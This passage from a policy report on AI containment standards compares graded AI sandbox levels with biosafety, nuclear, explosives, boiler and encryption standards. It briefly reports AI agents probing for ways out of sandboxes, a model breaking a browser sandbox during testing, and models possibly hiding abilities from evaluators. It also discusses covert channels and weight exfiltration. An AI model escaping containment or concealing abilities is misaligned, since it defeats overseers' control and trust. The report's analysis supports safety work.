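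The caution delayed research and took computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A provisional level can also become permanent. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. A standard would have to specify what evidence is enough to lower the level and who decides.

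A sensible standard would combine three of these rules. It could use fixed steps to decide which barriers an operator must build, assign untested models a provisional high level, and give the attacker a margin in each test. The formula is more useful to the committee, which could use it to check roughly whether the steps are in the right places.

### How do you test a model before you know its level?

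A developer has to measure a model's abilities to know how strongly to contain it. These tests also need containment, often the strongest kind, because testers remove the model's refusals, give it tools and try to elicit its most harmful behavior.

OpenAI had to choose the barriers for testing Astra before it knew whether the model was Critical, because it could establish that only by letting the model demonstrate Critical capabilities. In one test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another, it built an attack that broke out of a browser's own sandbox.

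Part of the answer is to test in an order that limits the damage from a wrong guess:

1. Before training, the developer assigns a provisional level from the previous model's results and the size of the new run. Unless there is a good reason otherwise, this should be at least one step above the previous model's level.
2. During training, testers question checkpoints that have no tools and no network.
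3. If the results allow, they give the model tools inside a sealed replica of a real network.
4. They consider an outside connection only after that.

If a test finds a dangerous ability, the containment level should rise at once. A test that finds none deserves more suspicion, because the model may have hidden an ability or the testers may have failed to elicit it. The same model can also gain an ability later, when somebody gives it better tools. It would be reasonable to lower the level only after a second team, with an incentive to find the ability, has failed to find it.

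This procedure would be a heavy burden if applied to every small experiment, so OpenAI limits it with a capability cut-off. It requires its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This cut-off is easy to apply, although somebody still has to estimate whether an unfinished model has passed it.

The procedure fails when even the highest level is too weak for the new model, because no provisional level would be safe. In that case, the developer should not start the run.

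### One model in three settings

Suppose a model can find unknown flaws in well-defended software. A company offers it as a chat product, uses it internally as a coding agent, and tests its hacking ability with the safeguards off. The weights are the same in all three cases. The levels below are illustrative and range from 1 to 4.

| | Chat product | Internal coding agent | Safeguards-off cyber evaluation |
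|---|---|---|---|
| What it can reach | The conversation | Source code, internal services, some credentials | Replica targets only |
| How long it acts alone | One reply | Hours or days | Hours or days, often in many copies |
| Refusals and filters | On | On, but looser for staff | Off |
| What containment must mainly prevent | Harmful requests from users | Sabotage and misuse of valid access | Attacks on real systems |
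| Containment level | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In the chat product, the model has few ways to act directly because a person has to act on its answers. That person may be malicious, so filters and account checks matter a great deal. The coding agent can change files and use credentials when nobody is watching, so it needs narrow permissions, review of the code it writes and a monitor that it cannot edit. In the evaluation, the model can reach fewer systems, but testers have told it to attack and have removed safeguards that might have made it refuse, so one wrong network setting could expose an outsider's computer.

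The coding agent arguably belongs at level 4 too. An operator can seal an evaluation completely, but a coding agent is useless without access to real code. The evaluation therefore needs stronger isolation, while the coding agent needs closer monitoring. A single number hides this difference, which an auditor would want to see. Separate scores for isolation, permissions and monitoring, like the layer scores in the sandbox taxonomy, would be more informative.

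The weights should have the same protection in all three settings, since a thief would get the same file from any of them. A standard therefore needs one level for the weights, set mainly by capability, and another for each use of the model. RAND's scale could supply the level for the weights. A company with a single level for everything would probably either restrict its chat product too much or contain the model too weakly during evaluations.

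Developers already do some of this. OpenAI applies its strictest security to all work involving Astra and to cyber-related work with its other models. A less capable model in a hacking test may therefore be contained more strictly than a more capable one that answers customers' questions. One of Anthropic's four thresholds depends on a system's ability, how heavily people rely on it, and how much access it has to sensitive assets. That threshold requires only a "moderate capacity" for acting alone and for subterfuge.

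A model's setting can also change without retraining. Giving the chat product the ability to run code or read a user's email would make it an agent, so the company would have to reassess it before switching the feature on.

### Does the scale have a top?

Biosafety levels stop at four, and RAND's security levels stop at five. Anthropic's original scale was open-ended, with "ASL-N" as a placeholder for whatever came after ASL-4. Kasirzadeh objected that an open-ended scale might create a false sense of safety by implying that safeguards can always grow along with capabilities.

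Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, argued from the theory of computation that no general method can guarantee containment. A machine of that kind could run any program, they reasoned, so certain containment would require a way to tell in advance whether any given program will harm people. Their proof that no such method exists goes roughly as follows:

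1. Suppose there is a perfect checker. For any program and any input, it correctly answers whether running that program on that input would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if *T* finishes, and causes none if *T* runs for ever.
4. So the checker's answer about the new program also settles whether *T* finishes.
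5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can settle this for every program and input. This is the halting problem.
6. The perfect checker therefore cannot exist.

The proof is sound, but it shows much less about a real sandbox than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a single method that works for all programs, but not a proof about one restricted system. For example, it is easy to prove that a program stops if all it does is print one word, even though no method can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

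Operators can also contain a program without answering the checker's question. An operator who cuts the power after an hour does not need to know whether the program would have finished. A gatekeeper can block every action it cannot confirm is safe, and the proof rules out only a gatekeeper that always gives an answer and is always right. A machine with no network connection cannot send an email, whatever program it runs.

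These replies are partly convincing, but the measures they propose would each make the system less useful. Blocking every doubtful action would stop a lot of harmless work. The machine without a network still produces output for somebody to read, and deciding whether a long piece of code is safe to use is a version of the original problem. Lampson's covert channels also remain, because a mathematical proof about a program may not cover the physical machine it runs on.

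A standard should therefore never certify that a barrier will contain every model. It could certify a named system, with stated restrictions, against an attacker of stated ability. The strictest level would then forbid running the model at all, or at least running it with tools, when nobody can make a convincing case for any available barrier. Four developers in the study came partway to such a rule, scoring 50% for their commitments to halt if safeguards fell short. OpenAI's commitment was to halt further development at critical thresholds, and xAI's was that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

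### Why are the upper levels so thin?

The defences are still being developed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from 2026, is a first revision of requirements for RAND's highest security level, and aims for security that could "plausibly" defeat the most capable states. RAND's experts agreed much less about what strong attackers can do than about what weak ones can do. Several told RAND that most of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public, so those drafting a standard have little evidence to work from.

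The thresholds are no easier to define. Anthropic has changed its definition of automated research twice since February 2026. It now counts the threshold as met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, in a way that suggests it will accelerate further. The company concedes that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

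Developers also have a commercial reason to stay vague, because a detailed promise is expensive to keep and rivals need not match it. But Anthropic's argument that a fixed list of controls is too rigid deserves to be taken seriously, since few people writing such a list in 2023 would have planned for 1,200 agents sharing an unsanctioned message board. Anthropic prefers to require a strong argument that the risk is low, though it admits that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

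Leaving the details until later also causes problems. OpenAI released its first model rated High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and had one rated Critical by September. Its framework had not described containment for Critical models in any detail, so OpenAI was still defining the requirements in August, when the model was already in development and much of the company's research was on hold.

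A standard could reduce that scramble by setting the test for the next level before anyone needs it, while leaving the choice of barriers open. Anthropic once had a similar rule for capability tests. It promised to define the evaluations for each level by the time it had built models at the level below, then dropped the promise in March 2025 as needlessly complex. Under a narrower version for containment, a developer would state, before training a model at one level, which attacks a barrier at the next level must withstand.

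## What do biosafety levels teach?

Biologists have graded containment for decades, and Anthropic loosely modelled its original AI Safety Levels on their system, as Kasirzadeh notes. A laboratory's biosafety level (BSL) is a combination of working practices, equipment and building design that keeps infectious material away from staff and the public. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) produces the main US guide, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, with the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It defines four levels, each of which adds to the one below.

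| Level | Typical agents | What changes physically |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill | Staff work on open benches, and the laboratory need not be separate from the rest of the building |
| BSL-2 | Microbes that pose a moderate hazard | Staff restrict access during work and use a safety cabinet for anything that may splash or create an aerosol |
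| BSL-3 | Microbes that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | The laboratory is separate, with double doors, inward airflow and filtered exhaust air |
| BSL-4 | Dangerous, exotic microbes that may spread through the air and have no vaccine or treatment | Staff use sealed cabinets, or wear full-body suits with their own air supply |

At BSL-3, the building becomes part of the barrier. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) describes airlocks and air pressure kept lower than in the surroundings. If a door seal fails, air leaks in rather than out. A network gateway that blocks all traffic when it breaks works on the same principle.

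### How a laboratory chooses its level

Biologists sort microbes into four risk groups according to how severe the disease is, how easily it spreads and whether a treatment exists. The biosafety level (BSL) also depends on the planned procedure, so a microbe in risk group 3 does not automatically call for BSL-3. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* gives the example of tuberculosis bacteria, which are much less likely to infect anyone in a sealed culture than in a concentrated sample that a technician breaks up with ultrasound.

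The laboratory therefore starts with the hazards of the microbe and then considers the hazards of the work, such as aerosols, needles, animals or large volumes. It chooses a level and any extra precautions, and a biosafety specialist or committee reviews the choice. The laboratory also checks whether its staff have the skills they need, and it repeats the assessment as the work changes.

The same microbe can require different biosafety levels for different uses. This supports giving one AI model different containment levels as a chat product, a coding agent and the subject of a cyber evaluation.

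### From Asilomar to the NIH guidelines

In the early 1970s researchers learned to combine DNA from different organisms. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* says many of these researchers were biochemists with less experience of biological hazards than microbiologists had. Scientists called for a voluntary moratorium on such experiments until an international conference could assess the risks.

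That conference met at Asilomar, California, in 1975. Participants agreed that containment should be an essential part of an experiment's design, and that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They also recommended containment levels for different classes of experiment.

Nobody could measure the risk yet. According to *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms*, participants at the conference accepted that early estimates would be intuitive and expected scientists to re-examine the containment levels as they learned more. NIH issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them in 1978, as experience with the experiments did not support the early fears.

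Asilomar is an encouraging precedent for setting strict rules before the evidence is complete, but the reason those rules could be relaxed may not apply to AI. A familiar laboratory bacterium changes little from year to year, so a safe year of experiments is evidence about the next. A new AI model, however, may have abilities that its predecessor lacked.

### Why WHO moved away from fixed levels

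Earlier editions of the World Health Organization (WHO) biosafety manual used risk groups and biosafety levels. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) explains that this led people to believe that a microbe's risk group directly determined the laboratory's level. WHO now asks laboratories to estimate how likely an exposure is and how bad the consequences would be. In WHO's example, a sealed vial of blood containing Ebola virus poses no risk to staff until they come into contact with the blood.

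Every laboratory must meet core requirements, including good technique, training and waste treatment. If these do not reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the laboratory adds "heightened control measures" chosen for the particular work. Maximum containment is for work with very high risks, especially where a release could be catastrophic.

COVID-19 testing shows the practical benefit of matching containment to the work being done. People could do rapid tests outside a laboratory, while isolating the live virus called for heightened controls. Requiring the same containment for both would have wasted money and delayed testing, particularly in poor countries.

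The weakness of this approach is that it depends on who makes the assessment. WHO lists inadequate or ignored risk assessments among the causes of laboratory exposures. An inspector can check a door or a filter more easily than challenge a laboratory's judgement that a risk is acceptable. The problem would be worse in AI, where the company making that judgement may be racing to release its model.

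WHO's core requirements suggest a compromise in which an AI standard could set minimum barriers that no company may remove, such as a monitored gateway and a working shutdown, and use the risk assessment to decide what to add.

### Who makes laboratories comply?

Much of biosafety relies on advice. CDC and NIH describe their biosafety manual as advisory and "not intended to be a regulatory document", though they recognise that some people use it as one. More than 200 specialists contributed to the sixth edition, and their involvement gives the manual authority even where no law requires its use.

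NIH has more power over the institutions it funds. Its 1976 guidelines required them to set up biosafety committees to oversee recombinant DNA experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that each committee must have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the local community. AI companies could easily adopt the requirement for outside members. Making funding conditional on compliance would be less useful, because the largest developers do not depend on research grants.

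Some governments also require a licence to work with certain microbes. In the UK, the Specified Animal Pathogens Order 1998 made it illegal to work with foot-and-mouth virus without one.

Laboratories can also follow ISO 35001, an international management standard that covers risk assessment, training, incident reporting and continual improvement. Garbuglia and colleagues report that few laboratories use it and that not all licensing authorities require certification. The standard does not fully cover the building itself, so a certificate is better evidence of how a laboratory manages risk than of whether its walls and pipes are sound. Garbuglia and colleagues propose an independent international auditing body.

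International oversight is so weak that there is no agreed count of BSL-4 laboratories. Garbuglia and colleagues cite figures of 43, 69 and 110, from sources that counted in different ways. One survey they cite found 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, but the true number is probably higher because many countries have no mandatory reporting. An AI containment standard would have the same problems without a register of the places that test dangerous models and a requirement that they report incidents.

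### The leak at Pirbright

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle and other livestock, broke out on farms near Pirbright in Surrey. The strain was not believed to be circulating in nature, but laboratories at Pirbright were using it. The government-funded Institute for Animal Health (IAH) shared the site with Merial, a vaccine manufacturer, and a small company called Stabilitech.

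The virus probably escaped through the drains; the laboratories' air handling and filtration were sound. *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) concluded that live virus very likely entered the waste pipes from Merial, which grew the virus in 6,000-litre batches. Merial disinfected its waste chemically, but Spratt was not convinced that this killed all the virus at such a scale. The waste then flowed through old pipes to a final treatment plant that IAH managed.

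Investigators found unsealed manholes and cracked pipes with tree roots growing through them. The UK workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out the likely sequence in *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007). Virus leaked into the soil, perhaps helped by heavy rain in July, and construction vehicles picked up contaminated mud. Some of the vehicles then drove along a road that passed the first infected farm.

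Spratt also thought this was the most likely route, but warned that investigators might never establish the cause. Genetic tests could not show whether the virus came from IAH or Merial, because their strains were almost identical.

Government inspectors knew that live virus might enter the drains, so they treated them as part of the site's containment, which was in the strictest category. IAH, Merial and the environment department, Defra, had discussed replacing the pipes for several years, but nobody had provided the money. Merial's site director accepted that the waste probably contained live virus, but IAH's biological safety officer appeared not to know this.

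Callaghan (2007), in *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens*, found that it was not clear who was ultimately responsible for biosecurity across the site. He said the site needed a "controlling mind", a person or governing body in charge of the whole. According to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007), HSE had found that Merial met its own duty to treat its waste before sending it on. A company can evidently comply with its part of the rules while the shared system leaks.

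Defra had a conflict of interest as well. It licensed and inspected the site, but it also paid for about 65% of IAH's work there. Callaghan thought an independent regulator faced with Merial's letters about the state of the drains would at least have asked for confirmation that they were working. He recommended that HSE take over inspection and enforcement, and the government accepted. The outbreak cost more than £100 million, by early estimates.

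Callaghan also wanted a common set of containment measures, with exceptions that the regulator could approve based on a risk assessment. That would keep some of WHO's flexibility without letting laboratories approve their own exceptions. AI companies will need exceptions too, and the same arrangement could work for them if there were a competent regulator.

### How far does the analogy with AI hold?

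A laboratory that orders a known virus can usually look up its hazard classification before it arrives. Those classifications rest on a long record of infections. A 1949 survey had already found 1,342 laboratory infections, 39 of them fatal. AI developers have a much shorter record to draw on, and they often have to run a new model to find out what it can do.

Biologists also face unknown hazards, though, and their approach is worth copying. Under the BSL-4 criteria, which Florida State University's *BSL-4* reproduces, staff should handle a close relative of a BSL-4 microbe at that level until they have enough data to justify a lower one. Genetic modification can also create risks that the parent organism's classification doesn't reflect. A developer that retrains a model or gives it new tools should be similarly reluctant to rely on the model's old classification.

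The most important difference is that a virus doesn't plan. The virus got from Pirbright to a farm because of a leak, and probably rain, digging and a passing vehicle, whereas OpenAI's agents kept looking for ways out. An engineer can test an air filter and expect it to perform similarly next week, because particles don't learn to get past it. Under the US manual, operators of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories test their facilities every year or after a significant change, but a sandbox would need testing far more often than once a year.

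Procedural errors by staff accounted for 69.3% of the 309 laboratory incidents in the survey. Biosafety's emphasis on training, written procedures and checks is therefore most relevant to AI incidents that began with a human mistake, such as the open connection in Irregular's tests.

Biosafety levels can reasonably stop at four because even the deadliest known microbe is a physical thing that a sealed cabinet can hold, and being more lethal does not help a virus escape. But a more capable AI model may well be better at leaving its sandbox, so even a fourth or fifth AI level could not be guaranteed to contain every future model. WHO's process allows for this kind of limit, since a laboratory that cannot reduce the remaining risk enough may have to stop the work.

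AI also changes faster than biosafety manuals are revised. The fifth edition of the US manual came out in 2009 and the sixth in 2020, whereas OpenAI went from its first High-rated cyber model to a Critical one in about seven months. WHO puts much of its technical detail in separate monographs on subjects such as safety cabinets and protective equipment. An AI standard could likewise have a short core text that seldom changes and technical annexes that a smaller group can revise quickly.

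Laboratory workers have a personal reason to be careful, because a dangerous microbe often infects them first. AI developers' staff are rarely the victims when an agent breaks into another company. Pirbright is closer to AI in this respect, because foot-and-mouth disease mainly threatened other people's animals. British law required employers who shared a site to cooperate on health and safety, including at laboratories that handled human pathogens. Callaghan saw a need for an equivalent duty where the pathogen harms only animals.

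The lessons of Pirbright apply best to AI because they do not depend on how a virus behaves. OpenAI's package service, like the drains at Pirbright, was a supporting system that mattered as much as the main barrier. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about a network connection, much as Pirbright's two safety officers had different ideas of what was in the pipes. A containment standard could make one named person responsible for the whole boundary, including contractors' networks and shared services. That person would also need the authority to stop work and the money for repairs, since several people at Pirbright knew the pipes needed replacing but the work was not done.

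## What do other engineering standards teach?

Biosafety committees choose containment by judgement, but some engineers can calculate it. Regulators of explosives and early nuclear reactors used formulas to calculate a safe distance from the size of the hazard. Boiler rules began as a private standard and later became law. The standard for encryption devices is designed for products that people deliberately attack.

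### Explosives: a rule without steps

A store of explosives needs clear space around it, and the usual rule for how much is:

*D* = *K* × ∛*W*

Here *D* is the distance, *W* is the weight of explosive and *K* is a constant. Multiplying the weight by eight doubles the distance. With feet, pounds and an illustrative *K* of 40, a store of 1,000 pounds needs 400 feet and a store of 8,000 pounds needs 800 feet.

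The cube root comes from geometry. A blast spreads through a volume of air, and a sphere twice as wide has eight times the volume, so eight times the energy has about the same effect at twice the distance. *K* is partly a policy choice, because it depends on how much damage people will accept. A house gets a larger *K* than a neighbouring explosives store. The US Department of Defense's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation* (2022) has the full authority of the Secretary of Defense.

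A continuous rule has no threshold for an operator to stay just below. One per cent more explosive requires only about a third of one per cent more distance, so an operator gains almost nothing by slightly under-reporting the weight.

The cube-root rule still needed testing. In 1964 the US Bureau of Mines began measuring how far apart stores of ammonium nitrate must be so that one explosion does not set off the next. It used charges of up to 1,600 pounds, including smaller ones to check the rule. Until then, people had often taken distances from a general table because they had no valid data on these materials. Swisdak, of the Naval Surface Warfare Center, traces the blast effects in the military standard to a compilation of data from 1966.

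The rule is least reliable where data are scarce. In *Small Quantities For Research And Laboratories (SQRL) Test Program*, Crull and Hamilton warned that the military distances might be too cautious for very small charges, for which there was little test data. Too much distance only wastes laboratory space, but extending an AI formula to a model more capable than any yet tested could leave the barrier too weak.

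### Reactors: from distance to a tested building

Early nuclear engineers also relied on distance. Belles, Flanagan and colleagues (2019), in *Advanced Reactor Siting Policy Considerations*, date the first rule of thumb to 1948. It came from advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then oversaw nuclear power in the United States. They set the radius of the exclusion area around a reactor at:

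*R* = 0.01 × √*P*

*R* is in miles and *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The advisers assumed that half of the radioactive fission products would escape in a cloud, and wanted to keep the dose at the boundary below 300 rem, which is enough to kill some people. A 3,000-megawatt reactor, which produces about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, would need a radius of about 17 miles, which encloses more than 900 square miles of land.

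Electricity companies wanted their plants close to cities to save on transmission, so they needed a barrier other than distance. In *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a mid-1950s paper, McCullough, Mills and Teller recommended gas-tight buildings. They compared the hazard to making explosives and virulent poison under one roof, but concluded that an accident would probably do little mechanical damage outside the reactor's shield. The building therefore mainly had to hold in radioactive gas, although for some reactors it would have to be a pressure vessel.

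At first the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) judged each reactor site separately. In 1959 it informally rejected a small reactor at Jamestown, New York, and local officials accused it of applying a double standard. The dispute helped push the AEC to draft common criteria. But in *Site Criteria for Nuclear Reactors* (1960), its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called it unwise to publish detailed numbers "at this early stage of technology".

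The AEC nevertheless published a rule in 1962, which limited the radiation dose instead of fixing the distance. At the edge of the exclusion area, a person could receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid, in the first two hours of an assumed severe accident. The same limits applied over the whole accident at the outer edge of a wider zone with few residents. The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people had to be at least a third farther from the reactor than that outer edge.

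Containment buildings greatly reduced the exclusion area. For a 1,500-megawatt reactor, the old formula gives an exclusion radius of about 12 miles. In a draft table, the Atomic Energy Commission reduced this to 0.7 miles, with an evacuation zone out to 13.3 miles and the nearest city at least 17.7 miles away. The reactor would still be far from any city, but people could now live on most of the land in between.

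The new limits were partly a matter of convenience. Parillo (2019) notes in *Petition for Rule Making Accident Dose Criteria* that they did not conflict with sites the AEC had already approved, and calls the thyroid limit "somewhat arbitrary". An AI committee might similarly be tempted to choose a limit that every laboratory already meets.

The AEC admitted that it had too little experience to write detailed quantitative standards, and it called its rule an interim guide. But a 25-rem limit was still in force, in a modified form, in 2019. That year Parillo, an engineer at the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), petitioned to change it, after more than ten years of seeking support from colleagues. A provisional AI standard should therefore have an expiry date.

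### How a leak test works

In early accident calculations, engineers assumed that a reactor's containment building would stay intact and leak only at its design rate. If the real building leaked faster, people outside would receive a higher dose than calculated, so engineers had to measure the actual leak rate.

The AEC published the testing rule on 14 February 1973. Many plants were already running or nearly built, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1975) warned the operator of the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin that some might not comply. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix J to Part 50* (2011) makes the tests a condition of every operating licence for a water-cooled power reactor. It divides them into three types:

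| Test | What engineers do |
|---|---|
| Type A | Seal the whole building, pump in air to the required test pressure and measure how much escapes |
| Type B | Test hatches, seals and the places where cables pass through the wall |
| Type C | Test the valves that close pipes running through the wall |

In a Type A test, pressure readings alone can be misleading because air also loses pressure when it cools. The amount of air in a fixed volume is proportional to its pressure divided by its absolute temperature. At room temperature, cooling by 0.3°C lowers the pressure as much as losing about 0.1% of the air. Engineers therefore let the air settle and correct for temperature.

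The industry's test standard, sold by ANSI, covers both the whole building and individual leakage paths, but the tests reproduce only some of the conditions in an accident.

Operators can choose between two versions of the rule. Option A prescribes the tests and their schedule, while Option B is performance-based and lets plants with good results test less often. The NRC later commissioned a review of whether Option B was effective (Kauffman, 2002). AI regulators could plan such a review from the start, particularly if they let developers test less often after a run of good results.

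### Accidents within and beyond the assumptions

In the late 1970s, some NRC staff worried that engineers could make almost any site look acceptable on paper by adding safety systems. Parillo reports that a task force recommended fixed minimum distances, but the NRC kept the dose calculations after many objections. The staff's concern was reasonable, because distance still gives some protection when a calculation's assumptions are wrong.

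At Three Mile Island in 1979, a containment building worked in an accident that stayed roughly within its design assumptions. Designers had planned for a loss of cooling water, but not for operators making it worse. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Course (R-800)*, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. Operators did not recognise the leak, reduced the emergency water supply and later switched off pumps. Part of the core melted and some hydrogen burned, but the building held and most of the radioactive material stayed inside.

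At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami was larger than the designers had assumed. It flooded the emergency power equipment, and three reactors lost cooling and melted down. The containments leaked under the heat and pressure, and hydrogen explosions damaged the surrounding buildings. A leak test at the normal test pressure could not have shown that the designers had assumed too small a wave.

One wave had disabled several safety systems at once. For sites with more than one reactor, the Code of Federal Regulations lets operators set the surrounding zones for each reactor individually if an accident in one would not start an accident in another. Whether one failure can start another also matters for AI agents that share a network or can exchange messages.

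### Boilers: a private code becomes law

Members of Congress wanted the AEC to write a siting standard like the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Belles and colleagues explain that the AEC lacked ASME's operating experience and knew too little about the hazards of different reactors or how well their safeguards worked.

ASME had many failures to learn from. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* counts more than 2,000 boiler explosions in the society's first decade, the 1880s. Typical steam pressure rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, and many owners raised the pressure further to get more work from their boilers.

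On 10 March 1905, an old backup boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, while a newer one was under maintenance. The old boiler shot through three floors and the roof, trapping workers in a building that then caught fire. The explosion killed 58 people and injured 117. According to ASME's *Engineering History*, no US state had a legal code for boilers at the time. A manager at Hartford Steam Boiler, an insurance and inspection company, found no carelessness and blamed a defect that was "impossible to discover" (J. F. Ahern, *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code*, 2015).

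Massachusetts appointed a five-man board to write boiler rules, and in 1907 it passed a law on operating and inspecting steam boilers. Manufacturers objected to "needless government interference", but ASME helped overcome their opposition. In 1915 ASME published its own code, the 1914 edition, which it says was a single book of 114 pages.

The code gained legal force as almost every state wrote it into its own rules. A state that adopts the code does not need its own experts to write one, and a manufacturer can sell the same boiler across state lines. Inspectors who work for state governments or insurers do much of the checking, so ASME does not have to police every boiler. Insurers have good reason to be thorough, since they may have to pay if a boiler explodes.

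Boilers can also be tested safely. An inspector can fill one with water and raise the pressure above its normal working level. Water hardly compresses, so it stores little energy, and a weak boiler will usually leak or crack rather than explode. A sandbox has no equally harmless test, because a realistic test needs an attacker capable enough to do damage if it gets out.

The main warning from this history is that the code came only after decades of explosions. AI developers should not need that many accidents before they agree on rules. The incidents of 2026 are probably too few to justify a detailed design code, but they are enough to justify simple rules against faults that have already recurred, such as a network connection that nobody checked.

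### Encryption: a standard against an opponent

A cryptographic module is hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. Attackers study these products and look for weaknesses, so their standard is closer to AI containment than a boiler code is. The current US standard is FIPS 140-3, which the government approved in 2019. It has four levels:

| Level | Main protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic security, which can be software alone |
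| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering, and access according to a person's role |
| 3 | Stronger resistance to tampering, and checks on each operator's identity |
| 4 | A fully hardened module that also withstands attacks using abnormal temperature or voltage |

SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* describes the lowest and highest levels in similar terms. A laboratory rates several parts of a cryptographic module separately, and the lowest rating sets the overall level, so a strong physical enclosure cannot make up for poor key management. An AI standard could use the same rule so that a strong virtual machine could not compensate for an open network.

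A manufacturer cannot validate its own cryptographic module. An independent laboratory, accredited through a NIST programme, tests the module against written requirements. According to NIST, government reviewers then check each report and decide whether to validate the module. NIST runs this process with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. An international standard specifies the tests. SafeLogic says this is meant to keep results consistent between laboratories.

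The standard has force because the US government is a large customer. Under NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, a federal agency that has to encrypt information must treat unvalidated encryption as no protection. A company that wants to sell encryption to the government therefore has to submit it for validation and wait.

That queue can be very long. NIST reported a significant backlog in 2020, and in February 2024 it decided to allow provisional validation for modules submitted before 2024. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* reports that only 19 modules had by then completed the process under FIPS 140-3, although reviews began in 2022. Lawlor (2025), of the security company Lightship, counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and estimated that the whole programme had about 15 staff. He thought the 2024 measures had not shortened the wait much.

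One Amazon module spent at least 377 days on NIST's official list of cryptographic modules in process, from May 2025 to June 2026. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, the module waited 329 of those days for its review to start, and review and comments took the other 48. NIST's *Modules In Process List* explains that a report gets a reviewer only after the laboratory has paid a fee and staff are available.

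One module may not be typical, but a similar wait would be a serious problem for AI, because a developer might stop using a model before a year-long review of its sandbox was finished.

Certification can also discourage repairs. A certificate covers a particular version of a module, so fixing a flaw changes the product the laboratory tested. A customer may then have to choose between the approved version and a safer one. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) has procedures for updates and for flaws discovered after certification. An AI standard should let operators fix a dangerous flaw at once and have the change tested afterwards, with the affected agents paused in the meantime.

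### Where the physical comparisons fail

McCullough and colleagues joked that only a Maxwell's demon, which sorts molecules one at a time in a physics thought experiment, could make a sufficiently stable reactor misbehave. An AI agent can search for gaps in its containment, unlike steam, radiation or a virus.

This makes a sandbox much harder to test than a building. When engineers pressurise a reactor containment, the air pushes on every crack at once, including cracks missing from the drawings. No comparable test would find every channel out of a sandbox.

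Small leaks also matter differently in AI containment than in nuclear containment. If a building leaks twice as much radioactive gas, people outside receive roughly twice the dose, so a regulator can sensibly permit a small leak. A small flaw in a sandbox, however, may give an agent access to the whole internet.

A permitted leak rate makes sense for AI mainly as a way to protect a model's weights. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and only 20 gigabytes can leave each day, copying all of them out by that route would take at least 100 days.

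Encryption modules, like AI sandboxes, face opponents that search for gaps. But a module does a narrow job, and its attacker usually starts outside it, whereas an AI agent starts inside its sandbox.

The formulas are also hard to apply to AI because there is no agreed quantity to put into them. Engineers can measure pounds of explosive, kilowatts of heat and steam pressure before an accident, and they generally agree on the result. AI developers can measure the computing power used to train a model, but two models trained with the same amount can have different abilities, and either becomes more dangerous when given tools. Test scores measure abilities more directly, but they depend on the tasks and on how hard the testers tried to draw those abilities out.

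Even with an agreed score for models, we would not know how much stronger a barrier should be as the score rises. A model with twice the score might need a barrier twice as strong, or a hundred times as strong. Blast distance grows with the cube root of the explosive's weight because of how energy spreads through space, but nobody has derived a similar law for agents and sandboxes.

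## Could the formal standards bodies write it?

The formal bodies could write part of a containment standard, mainly the rules that security specialists already agree on, but they would probably be too slow to keep its technical tests up to date. The most active on AI are ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which share an AI committee called SC 42. That committee has already published a document on controlling AI systems, which covers some of what containment requires.

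### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO and IEC are private organisations in which each country has one vote. They don't set their own agenda, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* points out, so somebody has to propose a containment standard before work can start. A national standards body or another committee can do this.

ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in their *Directives, Part 1*, the first rulebook to apply in full to both organisations.

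| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | No fixed period |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft; the chair can skip this stage |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks; unnecessary if the enquiry leads to no technical changes |
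| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks |

With one committee draft and the usual periods, voting and commenting alone take 38 weeks, or almost nine months.

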